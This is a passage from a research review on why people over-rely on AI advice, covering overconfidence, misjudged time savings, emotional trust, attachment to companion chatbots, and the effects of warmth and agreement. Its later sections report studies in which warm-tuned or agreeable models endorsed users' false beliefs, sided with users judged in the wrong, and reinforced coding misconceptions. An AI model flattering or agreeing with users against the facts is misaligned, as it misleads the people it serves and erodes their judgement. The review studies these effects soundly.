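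| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a (314 people) | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Study 1b (310) | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Study 2 (812), no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 (843), no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
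| Study 4 (853), no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Without stakes, people with AI were right about a third as often as people without it (9.2% versus 27.5%, pooled across experiments). They answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers they would otherwise have given. In Study 2, the only one that measured confidence, people with AI were also much more confident. Without stakes, average confidence was 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without it. With stakes, the averages were 73.5 and 37.7.

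Stakes helped a little. In Study 3, people who could lose money asked the AI about an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those who could not. Stakes made people with AI more accurate in all three experiments. In Studies 3 and 4, stakes also made them somewhat more willing to say "I don't know", though still far less willing than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would make stakes less effective at getting people to say "I don't know", but found no evidence of this in any of the experiments.

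They argue that sensible delegation can't explain the results because the advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. When the researchers put the same questions to three well-known commercial models in July 2026, all three failed the hardest question but often got the others right, so it was reasonable to expect an AI to know the colour of a football kit. A right answer won 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents, so answering pays on average whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. People with AI put their confidence at about 74 out of 100, and given that confidence, they were right to answer.

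The experiments therefore show that the AI's answers made people far too confident. They don't show that AI also lowered the confidence people need before they will answer. Marcoccia and colleagues leave the mechanism open, and they haven't tested an AI that is usually right. With such an AI, fewer "I don't know" responses would often be an improvement.

### Misjudging oneself and the tool

People who work with AI also overrate their finished work. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. They averaged about 13 correct answers, three more than people who had worked without AI in an earlier study, but overestimated their scores by about four points. The same pattern appeared in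 a second experiment with 452 people, which had its own unaided group and offered money for accurate self-assessment.

People tend to overrate themselves without AI too, so ChatGPT can't have caused all of the four points. In this kind of test, the weakest performers usually overestimate their scores the most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. This pattern disappeared among people using ChatGPT. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) suggests this is because AI removes a clue that people use to judge their own competence. A novice's essay normally reads like one, but with AI a novice can produce an essay that looks like an expert's.

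People with higher AI literacy scores were more confident about their answers and judged them less accurately. This is only a correlation, but it gives teams a reason to test whether a training course reduces over-reliance before they depend on it.

People may also misjudge what they could do without help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites earlier research on learning, in which people who practised a task with support tended to overestimate how well they understood it when tested without that support.

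People also misjudge how much AI saves them. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three experiments with 2,691 people on 24 short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. One group said they would use AI for 33% of the tasks, but a second group, who did the tasks, used it for 47%. On the easier tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%.

The second experiment randomly assigned people to work with or without AI. Others had predicted that AI would save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5 seconds, which could have been due to chance. On the easier tasks, people were 10 seconds slower with AI, largely because of the time spent writing prompts. The predictions were accurate for work without AI but too low for the time tasks would take with it. Tasks felt easier with AI, though by less than people had expected, so some may have used it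 for comfort rather than speed.

Experience with AI made the misjudgement worse. In the third experiment, people who had to do two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had done the first two alone. Those who had started with AI were also less likely to recognise that the later tasks were quicker to do without it. Yu and colleagues measured how often people use AI, not how often they accept its mistakes. Their results still matter for over-reliance because people who weigh the effort of working without AI must first estimate that effort, and the participants estimated it poorly.

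### What workers say about checking

A film quiz is very different from a job in which mistakes upset clients. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 real tasks and reported whether they had thought critically while doing them, for example by checking the output against other sources. All results are self-reported.

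People said they had thought critically in 59% of the tasks. The odds of reporting critical thinking were about half as high for each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, in the AI's ability to do the task. They were about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in their own ability. Overall trust in generative AI had no clear link to critical thinking once the analysis included confidence in the AI on the particular task.

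The most common reason people gave for not thinking critically was that they trusted or relied on the AI (83 people). Others considered the task trivial (55), had no time (44) or said that checking was not their job (11). A salesperson explained that missing a daily quota could mean losing the job, which left little time to think about the AI's output. Some people wanted to check the output but couldn't, and 58 found it hard to judge, often because they didn't know the subject well enough.

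The survey can't show whether confidence in AI reduces critical thinking, or whether people who check less become more confident because they find fewer mistakes. Lee and colleagues also didn't measure accuracy, so their data can't distinguish a worker who rightly left a good draft alone from one who missed an error. A survey is also poorly suited to detecting cognitive surrender, because people who never thought of checking can't report a reason for not doing so.

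### When deferring is rational

Many of the workers' reasons sound sensible, and people who defer to AI may often be right to do so. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since a system may be statistically better than the person using it. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's business publication, that turning off thought can be good in many cases but is unwelcome in education and health care.

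A simple calculation shows when checking is worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability that the AI's answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches and fixes the error, *L* the loss if the error gets through, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking pays when

*p × d × L > c*

Suppose an error would cost $100, and a check takes $5 worth of time and fixes 60% of errors. If the AI is wrong half the time, a check saves $30 on average, so it is well worth making. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, a check saves only $3 on average, and the user is better off accepting the answer unchecked. The break-even error rate is about 8%. If the AI is wrong 3% of the time, an error would have to cost more than about $278 for the check to be worthwhile.

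The calculation accounts for much of the evidence. A bigger maze raises *c* and a bigger bonus raises *L*, and people responded to both as the calculation predicts. Most of the reasons workers gave Lee and colleagues also fit. A trivial task has a small *L*, a worker with no time has a high *c*, one who doesn't know the subject has a low *d*, and one who trusts the AI believes *p* is low.

It also shows how a choice can be sensible for the user and bad for others. Checking takes the salesperson's time, while a customer or the employer may bear most of the loss from an error. Telling the salesperson to be more careful would change little unless the quota also changed.

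But people have to act on their estimate of *p*. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and the AI in the film quiz was nearly always wrong. Anyone who had known this would have checked the answers or ignored them. Participants didn't know how often the AI was wrong, and in Shaw and Nave's first two experiments nobody told them which answers were right. Following the advice may therefore have been a reasonable response to a mistaken estimate of *p*, so these experiments don't refute the claim that deferring is rational.

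Weighing costs against benefits doesn't explain why people's estimates are so wrong, or why they stay wrong. People who had just used AI for simple tasks became worse at judging whether it saved time, even though they had seen how long it took. People also overrated their test scores when an accurate estimate would have earned them money. Careful weighing should have corrected both errors. Effort therefore seems to explain when people check, given what they believe, and misjudgement to explain why those beliefs are often wrong. The evidence that people stop reasoning altogether is weaker, because a quick decision to trust an AI they overrate would produce the same results.

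The calculation also treats each answer separately. Lee and colleagues warn that workers who think critically only when the stakes are high get little practice at it, like Bainbridge's operators. Skipping a check on a routine email may do no harm today but still leave the worker less able to check a contract next year.

### Telling the causes apart in a product

A team can look for each cause among its own users. If effort is the main cause, over-reliance should fall when the team rewards accuracy or makes checking quicker while keeping the tasks the same. To look for misjudgement, the team can ask users to estimate how often the AI is wrong and how many of their own final answers are right, then compare both estimates with the true figures.

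Cognitive surrender is harder to establish because the team first has to rule out the other two causes. Users would need to know the AI's true error rate, have a quick way to check its answers, and lose something that matters to them if they were wrong. If they still accepted faulty answers they could have corrected, neither effort nor a mistaken estimate of the AI's accuracy would be a convincing explanation. Shaw and Nave came closest to these conditions in a third experiment, where pay and feedback together reduced surrender but did not end it.

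## Finding the cause: the user's feelings

A user's feelings can change any part of how they judge whether an answer is worth checking. A quiz-writer who has chatted with the same model every evening for months may think it less likely to be wrong about Johnny Cash, or may feel that looking him up would be disloyal. An anxious quiz-writer may dread an embarrassing mistake and check every answer, or may accept the first answer because that ends the worry. Since feelings could plausibly lead people to check more or less, researchers need experiments to find out which happens.

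Three kinds of feeling can affect reliance. People may bring a mood to the task, such as irritation after a bad meeting. Working with the AI may produce a feeling, such as relief when a draft appears. People may also become attached to a system they use for weeks or months. A product team can't control the moods users arrive in. It can observe feelings during the work in an ordinary user test, but it will miss attachment unless it follows users for long enough.

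### Measuring affective trust

In *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents*, Zieger, Dong and colleagues (2023) measured drivers' trust in small robots that advised them in a driving simulator. They measured both cognitive trust, which is based on ability, and affective trust, which is based on an emotional bond, by adapting questionnaires about trust between people. One affective statement was that the driver would "feel a sense of loss" without the robot, and another was that both sides had made "considerable emotional investment in our working relationship".

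Mistakes seemed to lower cognitive trust more than affective trust. Cognitive trust averaged 4.75 for a robot that was always right and 4.37 for one that got a third of its information wrong, a difference just short of statistical significance. Affective trust was 2.39 for the reliable robot and 2.33 for the unreliable one. If the same were true of chatbots, affective trust would be a poor guide to which answers to accept, because it would hardly fall when a system became less accurate.

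*Construction and validation of the Emotional Trust in Artificial Intelligence Scale (CEIA)* (Briones-Llamoctanta, Garnique Hinostroza and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer questionnaire that deals with AI directly. The researchers wrote 24 statements in four groups, about whether the AI seems sincere, accepts the user's feelings, recognises them, and forms a bond with the user. They tested the statements on 605 students in Peru. Their analyses gave different results for how many separate things the statements measure. One pointed to two, the researchers then settled on three, and a further analysis on different students fitted the planned four. Answers to all 24 statements were also extremely consistent with one another (0.975, where 1 is the maximum), so a team could use the total score but shouldn't rely much on separate scores for the four groups.

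The questionnaire also mixes feelings with beliefs. Briones-Llamoctanta and colleagues define emotional trust as the degree to which a person thinks an AI can understand and respond to emotions. Someone could judge a chatbot to be very good at this without feeling anything for it.

A short survey may not separate emotional from cognitive trust. In *Understanding Attitudes and Trust of Generative AI Chatbots for Social Anxiety Support* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 159 people rated six statements, including that chatbots give accurate information and that they act in the user's best interest. The ratings correlated closely enough for the researchers to treat them as one score. The researchers found the difference between the two kinds of trust only when they interviewed 17 of the participants.

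### A mood brought to the task

Zieger and colleagues had reason to expect mood to matter, because earlier research had found that it can affect trust between people. Happy people trusted a stranger more than sad people did, and angry people trusted least. Mood made no difference when people already knew the person they were judging.

The driving experiment had 48 college students. Sixteen spent 12 minutes writing about a happy memory, 16 wrote about something that had made them angry, and 16 wrote out their schedule for the previous day. They then drove a simulated car that mostly steered itself but sometimes needed them to take over. Each student drove once with the reliable robot and once with the unreliable one, which might warn of an obstacle three miles ahead when the obstacle was a quarter of a mile away. The robots spoke from a script, so the experiment did not involve generative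 AI.

Mood had no clear effect on the full scales for cognitive trust, affective trust or trust in automation, or on how often drivers took over when the robot asked. The happiness effect in the paper's title comes from a single statement about emotional investment. Happy drivers rated it 2.91 for the reliable robot and 2.28 for the unreliable one, while neutral drivers rated it 1.70 for the reliable robot. Angry drivers also expected less of a sense of loss (1.29, against 2.47 for happy drivers and 2.40 for neutral ones). Testing single statements when the whole scale shows no difference makes chance findings more likely. The writing task also worked better for anger than for happiness. Anger rose from 1.06 to 3.13 on a seven-point scale, while happiness rose from 3.93 to 4.40, which could have been due to chance.

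The experiment also doesn't show that mood has no effect on reliance. Groups of 16 are too small to reveal modest effects, and Zieger and colleagues suspect that drivers took over almost every time the robot asked because every event seemed urgent. The robots' errors were about details such as distance or the type of bad weather, so taking over was usually sensible even when the details were wrong. The experiment therefore didn't really measure over-reliance.

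The largest difference was in attention. The researchers paused each drive twice and asked the driver what was happening on the road. Happy drivers scored 52%, compared with 72% for angry drivers and 71% for neutral ones. If a good mood similarly affects people reading a chatbot's draft, they might miss errors without trusting the chatbot more than usual, and a trust questionnaire would not detect the problem.

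### Feelings that arise during the work

People often enjoy working with generative AI. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to work on real product-development problems alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Those working with AI reported more positive emotions, such as excitement, and fewer negative ones, such as anxiety and frustration.

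One possible reason is that the work went well. People working alone with AI produced solutions about as good as those from pairs without it, and most people enjoy doing well. Zieger and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which a more reliable agent left people with more positive emotions. So if a team finds that its happiest users accept the most output, it can't assume that happiness made them careless. The AI may have worked better for those users, giving them good reason to be happy and to accept its output.

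To separate users' feelings from output quality, researchers need cases where people feel differently about much the same output. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 1,701 people, that came close to this. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. Roughly two thirds chose the AI. The researchers then randomly assigned participants an AI or human partner, regardless of their choice, and told them which they had. Each pair exchanged text messages for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

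People who had chosen the AI and got it rated the conversation as more empathetic, enjoyable and satisfying than people who talked to a human. People who had wanted a human but got the AI were also more satisfied than those who talked to a human, but did not rate the conversation as more empathetic or enjoyable. When a language model graded the AI's messages for empathy, the scores did not differ between messages to people who had chosen the AI and messages to people who hadn't. The difference in feeling therefore seems to have come from what people wanted or expected. Because people made the first choice themselves, those who wanted an AI may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

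The conversation also affected whom people said they would choose for a future emotional conversation. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. People were assigned to a partner at random, so the partner must have caused the difference. Even people who had first asked for a human became more likely to choose an AI if they had talked to one.

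Some of this gap may reflect disappointment with the human partners, who were strangers signed up for the same online study. People who had chosen a human and got one felt less supported than they had expected. Shi and colleagues point out that the results might differ if the human partner were a friend or a therapist. The experiments also measured whom people would turn to, not whether they believed what the AI said.

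### Attachment over a month

A five-minute conversation can't show whether a preference lasts or becomes a need. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to one of three kinds of conversation. Some people had a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, some had a non-personal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the rest could talk about anything. The analysis covers 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Many of the others dropped out or missed too many daily tasks, so the results describe people willing to keep going.

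The researchers measured emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5, covering distress at being separated from the chatbot and the feeling of needing it. After the first week the average was only 1.45. The differences between groups were small. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, the researchers found that by the end of the month people using the neutral voice scored 0.07 points lower than people using text, and those using the expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower. People with personal topics scored 0.06 points lower than people who could talk about anything.

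The adjustment for time also makes the voice results hard to interpret. People spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the expressive one. If a voice makes people talk for longer, and talking for longer makes them more dependent, adjusting for time removes part of the voice's effect. The results compare voice and text at equal lengths of use, but a company choosing between them would want to know the total effect of each.

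People who used the chatbot more each day ended up more dependent, lonelier and less sociable. But they chose how long to talk, so dependence may have led to longer use. Higher trust in the chatbot also went with greater dependence. Fang and colleagues asked about trust at the end of the month and present this link as an idea for future experiments. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how people would have changed over the same four weeks anyway.

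The trial assigned the kind of conversation at random, so it gives clearer evidence about preferences. Shi and colleagues analysed the same 981 people, who said before and after the trial whether they would choose an AI, a human or both for discussing personal issues.

| Kind of conversation | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% |
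| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Time alone can't explain why the first two groups changed and the third didn't. The share who would choose a human also fell from 82.6% to 72.3% after personal conversations, but hardly changed after non-personal ones.

Personal conversations made people more willing to take their problems to an AI, but these people scored slightly lower on emotional dependence than those who could talk about anything. Preferring a chatbot for some conversations is evidently different from feeling unable to do without it. A team that measured only dependence would have missed the change in where people said they would go for support.

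### Letting the AI judge one's feelings

Attachment is a more direct risk for over-reliance when people ask a chatbot what their feelings mean or what to do about them. People with social anxiety, an intense fear of being judged in social situations, might have particular reason to do so, because the fear can make it hard to ask other people for help. In a survey by Wang and colleagues, people with severe or very severe symptoms had about three times the odds of being more willing to use a chatbot for support, compared with people without social anxiety. Milder symptoms made no clear difference. Most of this willingness was hypothetical, since only nine of the 111 people with symptoms had tried it.

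In the interviews, people with severe symptoms tended to value a chatbot that didn't judge them. One rehearsed what to say before seeing a human therapist, but didn't feel that pressure with a chatbot. Another had named the chatbot Alyssa and said it cheered them up like an older sister. People with milder symptoms talked more about invented references and the chatbot's poor memory of earlier conversations. Wang and colleagues conclude that for people with severe symptoms, emotional connection outweighed concerns about accuracy.

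The participant who had named the chatbot also suggested how such a bond might cause over-reliance, saying that people who feel an emotional connection are "more inclined to accept and believe what the other person says". The researchers did not test whether this participant, or anyone else, accepted more mistakes from the chatbot.

Real conversations show what this kind of reliance looks like. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, studied 114 conversation histories that 110 adults had donated from the companion apps Replika and Character.AI. The researchers looked for 14 behaviours that might indicate emotional over-reliance. Three of them are easy to confuse:

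- **Emotional dependence** is going to the AI for comfort or support. It appeared in 16 histories.
- **Parasocial trust** is treating the AI's advice on personal matters as credible. It appeared in 22.
- **Emotional deference** is giving the AI authority over what one's feelings mean or over an important personal decision. It appeared 87 times in 13 histories.

One user might ask a chatbot for comfort after an argument, while another defers to it by asking it to decide whether being upset was justified. In one of the histories, a man repeatedly asked a chatbot called Psychologist why a woman he liked had changed towards him and whether he should still try to see her. The chatbot had only his side of the story, so it could easily have been wrong about her, and he had no simple way to check.

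In the study, 63.2% of the histories contained at least one of the 14 behaviours. This headline figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the two most common behaviours were talking about one's private life and treating the AI as a companion. Five histories accounted for 60.7% of all the messages that showed any of the behaviours. The researchers found signs of harm in 12 histories, and harm sometimes occurred alongside deference. But the most common harm in those cases was dependency, which is nearly the same thing as the reliance itself. The study also can't show whether deference caused any harm.

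Emotional closeness doesn't always produce deference. One user who suggested dating the chatbot still objected when it blamed the user's emotional habits for problems in a human relationship. The user replied that they weren't naive and didn't need rescuing. But the same person also leaned on the chatbot's judgement, telling it that they would hold it responsible if a break-up went badly.

Nguyen and colleagues explain that over-reliance is harder to define in companionship than in a quiz, because there is no answer key for how much comfort is too much. They therefore look for reliance that becomes compulsive, excludes other people, or reduces the user's independence. This is a reasonable way to study companionship, but accepting wrong output is a different problem, and findings about one may not apply to the other.

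### An experiment that would test the link

Fang and colleagues measured dependence, Shi and colleagues measured preferences, and Wang and colleagues measured trust and willingness. None of these results shows whether a feeling makes people accept wrong answers they would otherwise have rejected. Shaw and Nave found a link between trust and following faulty advice, but they asked about trust afterwards, so the link doesn't show whether trust led people to follow the advice.

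A direct test would randomly assign people to procedures that change their feelings, then give everyone the same advice, some of it wrong. Each way that feelings could affect reliance needs a different comparison.

| Route | What the researchers would vary | What they would keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Mood brought to the task | Writing about an angry, anxious, sad or happy memory, or about an ordinary day | The AI and its advice |
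| Feeling during the work | An enjoyable or a tedious first task with the AI | The AI's accuracy on the first task, and its later advice |
| Attachment | A month of personal or non-personal conversations | The later advice, which comes from the familiar AI for half of each group and from an unfamiliar one for the rest |

People would answer each question before and after seeing the AI's advice, as in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel experiment. If a feeling lowers relative self-reliance without raising relative AI reliance, it has made people worse at telling right advice from wrong. If it also raises relative AI reliance, it has made them more willing to follow the AI in general.

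The participants should also estimate how often the AI is wrong. If a month of personal conversations leads people to accept more errors and to give a lower estimate, they may have come to overrate the AI's competence. That is a problem of cognitive trust, and accurate information about the error rate might help. If they accept more errors but their estimate stays the same, a bond with the AI or a lapse of attention is a likelier explanation, and an accuracy figure would probably help less.

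Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the driving study. Suppose people normally keep 70% of their correct answers when the AI is wrong, and a feeling lowers this to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual level of significance, researchers would need about 350 such cases in each group. If each person supplied four, as in the hotel experiment, each group would need about 90 people, or somewhat more because answers from the same person tend to be alike. With 16 people per group, as in the driving study, each group would supply only 64 cases.

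Testing for emotional deference requires a different task, because nobody can mark an interpretation of someone's feelings as simply right or wrong. Researchers could give participants an invented couple's messages and have the AI make a claim that the messages contradict, for instance that one partner never apologised. Participants who repeated the claim would have accepted a clear error about an emotional matter. Because the couple is invented, nobody would receive bad advice about a real relationship.

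## Finding the cause: a warm, human-like or agreeable system

Suppose the chatbot that named Johnny Cash had begun its reply with "Amazing question!" and ended by wishing the quiz-writer luck. Neither remark is evidence of where Cash was born, but the quiz-writer might have trusted the answer more because of them. The system's manner would then be part of the cause, and designers can change that more easily than they can change a user's mood.

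A system's manner can lead people to accept more errors in two ways. It can make them more willing to accept a wrong answer, or it can come with changes that make the model give more wrong answers. Researchers need to experiment on users to find the first effect and test the model to find the second. Products often combine a conversational style, warmth, agreement and displays of emotion, which people may experience simply as "human-like", but experiments that vary these features separately suggest they have different effects.

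### Conversation

Liao and Sundar (2026), in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a more conversational chatbot makes false information more believable. They told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose a question from a list and got a false answer, in either a highly conversational style or a less conversational one. One of the false answers was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

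People found the false answers more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the "negative machine heuristic", the mental shortcut of assuming that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. The conversational style made people less likely to assume this. The shortcut is a poor guide to medical facts, since a machine with no grasp of emotion could still correctly state that ginger doesn't replace chemotherapy. But it gave people some reason to be cautious, and the conversational style weakened that caution without giving them better reason to believe the answers.

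The experiment also tested a verification tool, which let people check whether evidence supported the answer. One group had no tool, a second saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, a third had to click a button to check before continuing, and a fourth could choose whether to click it. Trust fell only among people who clicked; the icon alone did not lower it. Nearly half of the people who had a choice clicked the button.

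People who chose to click may already have had doubts, so their lower trust doesn't show that the button had an effect. The compulsory button avoids this problem because it was assigned at random. But every answer in the experiment was false, so a team copying the button would need to test it with correct answers too, to see whether it causes under-reliance.

### Warmth and the user

Some conversational systems are warm, meaning that they seem friendly and well-intentioned. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) separated warmth from content by giving 199 people the same answers in two styles, neutral and warm. A chatbot rewrote the neutral answers with emojis and emotional words, and each warm answer opened with "Amazing question!" Participants answered six hard multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves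 in a mirror. The chatbot was right on three and wrong on three. Participants could also search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

With the warm version, the odds that people chose the chatbot's answer were about twice as high when it was wrong (p = 0.03) and nearly twice as high when it was right, although the second result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases over-reliance. But warmth seems to have made people more likely to follow the chatbot in general, without making them worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In Guo and colleagues' terms, it raised the reliance level, which could help users who follow a good system too rarely.

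The warm version did not clearly lower participants' accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

Warmth also made no detectable difference to whether people checked the chatbot's answers. Most had a fixed habit, with 82 people visiting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Those who trusted chatbots more in general were less likely to check. Removing the emojis therefore probably won't make people who never check start doing so. The two styles may have been too similar to show the full effect of warmth, because people rated even the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, and the warm one 5.66.

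### Warmth and the model

Yazan and colleagues fixed the answers in advance, but a company that makes its model warmer may change the answers too. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned the five models (trained them a little further) on the rewritten replies, and asked the original and warm models the same questions about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

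According to the paper's summary, warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. The average increase on plain questions was smaller, at 7.4 points, but the original models had error rates of only 4% to 35%, depending on the task. The increase was larger when a message also expressed sadness or a mistaken belief.

| What the user's message added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
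|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one of the paper's examples, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the belief, while the warm one sympathizes and agrees. The Oxford Internet Institute's page on the study (2026) gives a less obvious example. Most models say the claim that coughing can prevent a heart attack is a hoax, but a warm one might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response", which someone frightened and alone could read as encouragement.

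Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced their average increase in errors to 7.0 points. A company that ran only standard tests of knowledge and mathematics could easily miss this increase, because the warm models scored about as well as the originals on those tests, except that the smallest model's knowledge score fell.

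Telling a model to be warm, without further training, had smaller and less consistent effects. All five models date from 2024, and companies may now use training methods that avoid the trade-off. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher don't claim that every way of making a model warmer will make it less accurate.

Their experiment measured the models' answers, not whether users would believe them. Warmth might both produce more errors and lead people to accept a larger share of them, but this is an inference. Suppose a neutral model gets 12 of 100 questions wrong, and users accept half of those errors, or 6. A warm model with an error rate 7.4 percentage points higher would get about 19 wrong. If warmth also doubled the odds that users accept a wrong answer, they would accept two thirds of these, or about 13. Accepted errors would more than double, which neither effect would cause alone. This assumes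 that Yazan and colleagues' result applies to ordinary questions, and that people are no better at spotting the extra errors than the others.

### Agreement

Warm models were also more likely to agree with users' mistakes, but a model can be agreeable without being warm. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) studied how models agree with people's actions in personal disputes. The researchers first used 2,000 posts from an online forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the 11 models they tested said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

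Two experiments then tested how such agreement affects people. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read an AI reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. The AI had hidden instructions to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

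| Effect of an AI that agreed, compared with one that disagreed | Imagined dispute | Live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Trust in the AI's ability and reliability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals and integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |

People trusted the AI's ability more when it agreed with them, even though its advice about the imagined disputes was worse, at least by the forum's standards. They also described the agreeing AI as objective or fair about as often as they did the disagreeing one. They seem to have mistaken its support for an independent opinion, which people asking for advice usually want.

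The live chat is closer to real use but harder to interpret. Nobody knows who was right in those conflicts, so the agreeing AI may sometimes have deserved the higher trust. The disagreeing AI was also told to call people's actions unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so some of the difference may come from people's dislike of being condemned. A balanced reply might have earned as much trust as an agreeing one.

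In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared an agreeable AI with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. Across five studies with 3,075 people, they gave both versions the same instructions on tone, so only the response to the user's views was meant to differ. In one study, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two versions. They rated the agreeable version higher for understanding and validation, but not for practical advice or new perspectives.

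The longest study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Compared with the neutral group, people with the agreeable AI felt more understood by it and intended more strongly to act on its advice. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people.

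A stronger intention to follow advice is the closest of these measures to reliance, though it isn't necessarily over-reliance. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with an agreeable AI did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral AI did. This is some evidence that Cheng and colleagues found larger effects because they compared an agreeable AI with a condemning one, although the two teams measured different things.

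In the last study, 500 people briefly tried unlabelled agreeable, neutral and challenging versions, then picked one to continue with. In total, 54.6% chose the agreeable version, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging version more often praised its objectivity.

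### Agreement when there is a right answer

Unlike most personal disputes, programming tasks have answers that can be shown to be right or wrong. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 novices to improve two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. Each person used an agreeable chatbot for one program and a correcting chatbot for the other. In both cases, a separate AI identified what the user had misunderstood, and the chatbot then either supported the misunderstanding or corrected it.

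People using the agreeable chatbot corrected fewer of their misunderstandings, spent more time following unhelpful advice and ended up with worse programs. They relied on the two chatbots about equally, so the agreeable one seems to have done harm mainly by giving worse advice, rather than by making people trust it more. Yet people rated the two equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference. The correcting chatbot had an unusual advantage, because the AI that identified misunderstandings had access to the solutions, so the gap might be smaller with an ordinary chatbot that has to find the errors itself.

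Agreement doesn't always increase trust. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 100 people worked with a model that either agreed with users' factual mistakes or didn't. Those with the agreeing model acted as if they trusted it only 58% of the time, and said they trusted it less by the end, while the other group's trust rose. People may penalise agreement when they can see it is false, which would fit both studies. Bo and colleagues' novices usually couldn't see this, because they held the misconceptions the chatbot was supporting.

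The tone of the agreement matters too. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot that either adopted their opinion or kept presenting both sides, and either praised them or kept a neutral tone. When the chatbot gave praise, people found it less authentic if it agreed with them (3.55 out of 7) than if it stayed balanced (4.03). When its tone was neutral, they found it more authentic if it agreed (4.09) than if it stayed balanced (3.71). People who found the chatbot more authentic also trusted it more. The topic was a matter of opinion and the differences were modest, but the results suggest that obvious flattery can make users wary, while they may mistake agreement in a neutral tone for sound judgement.

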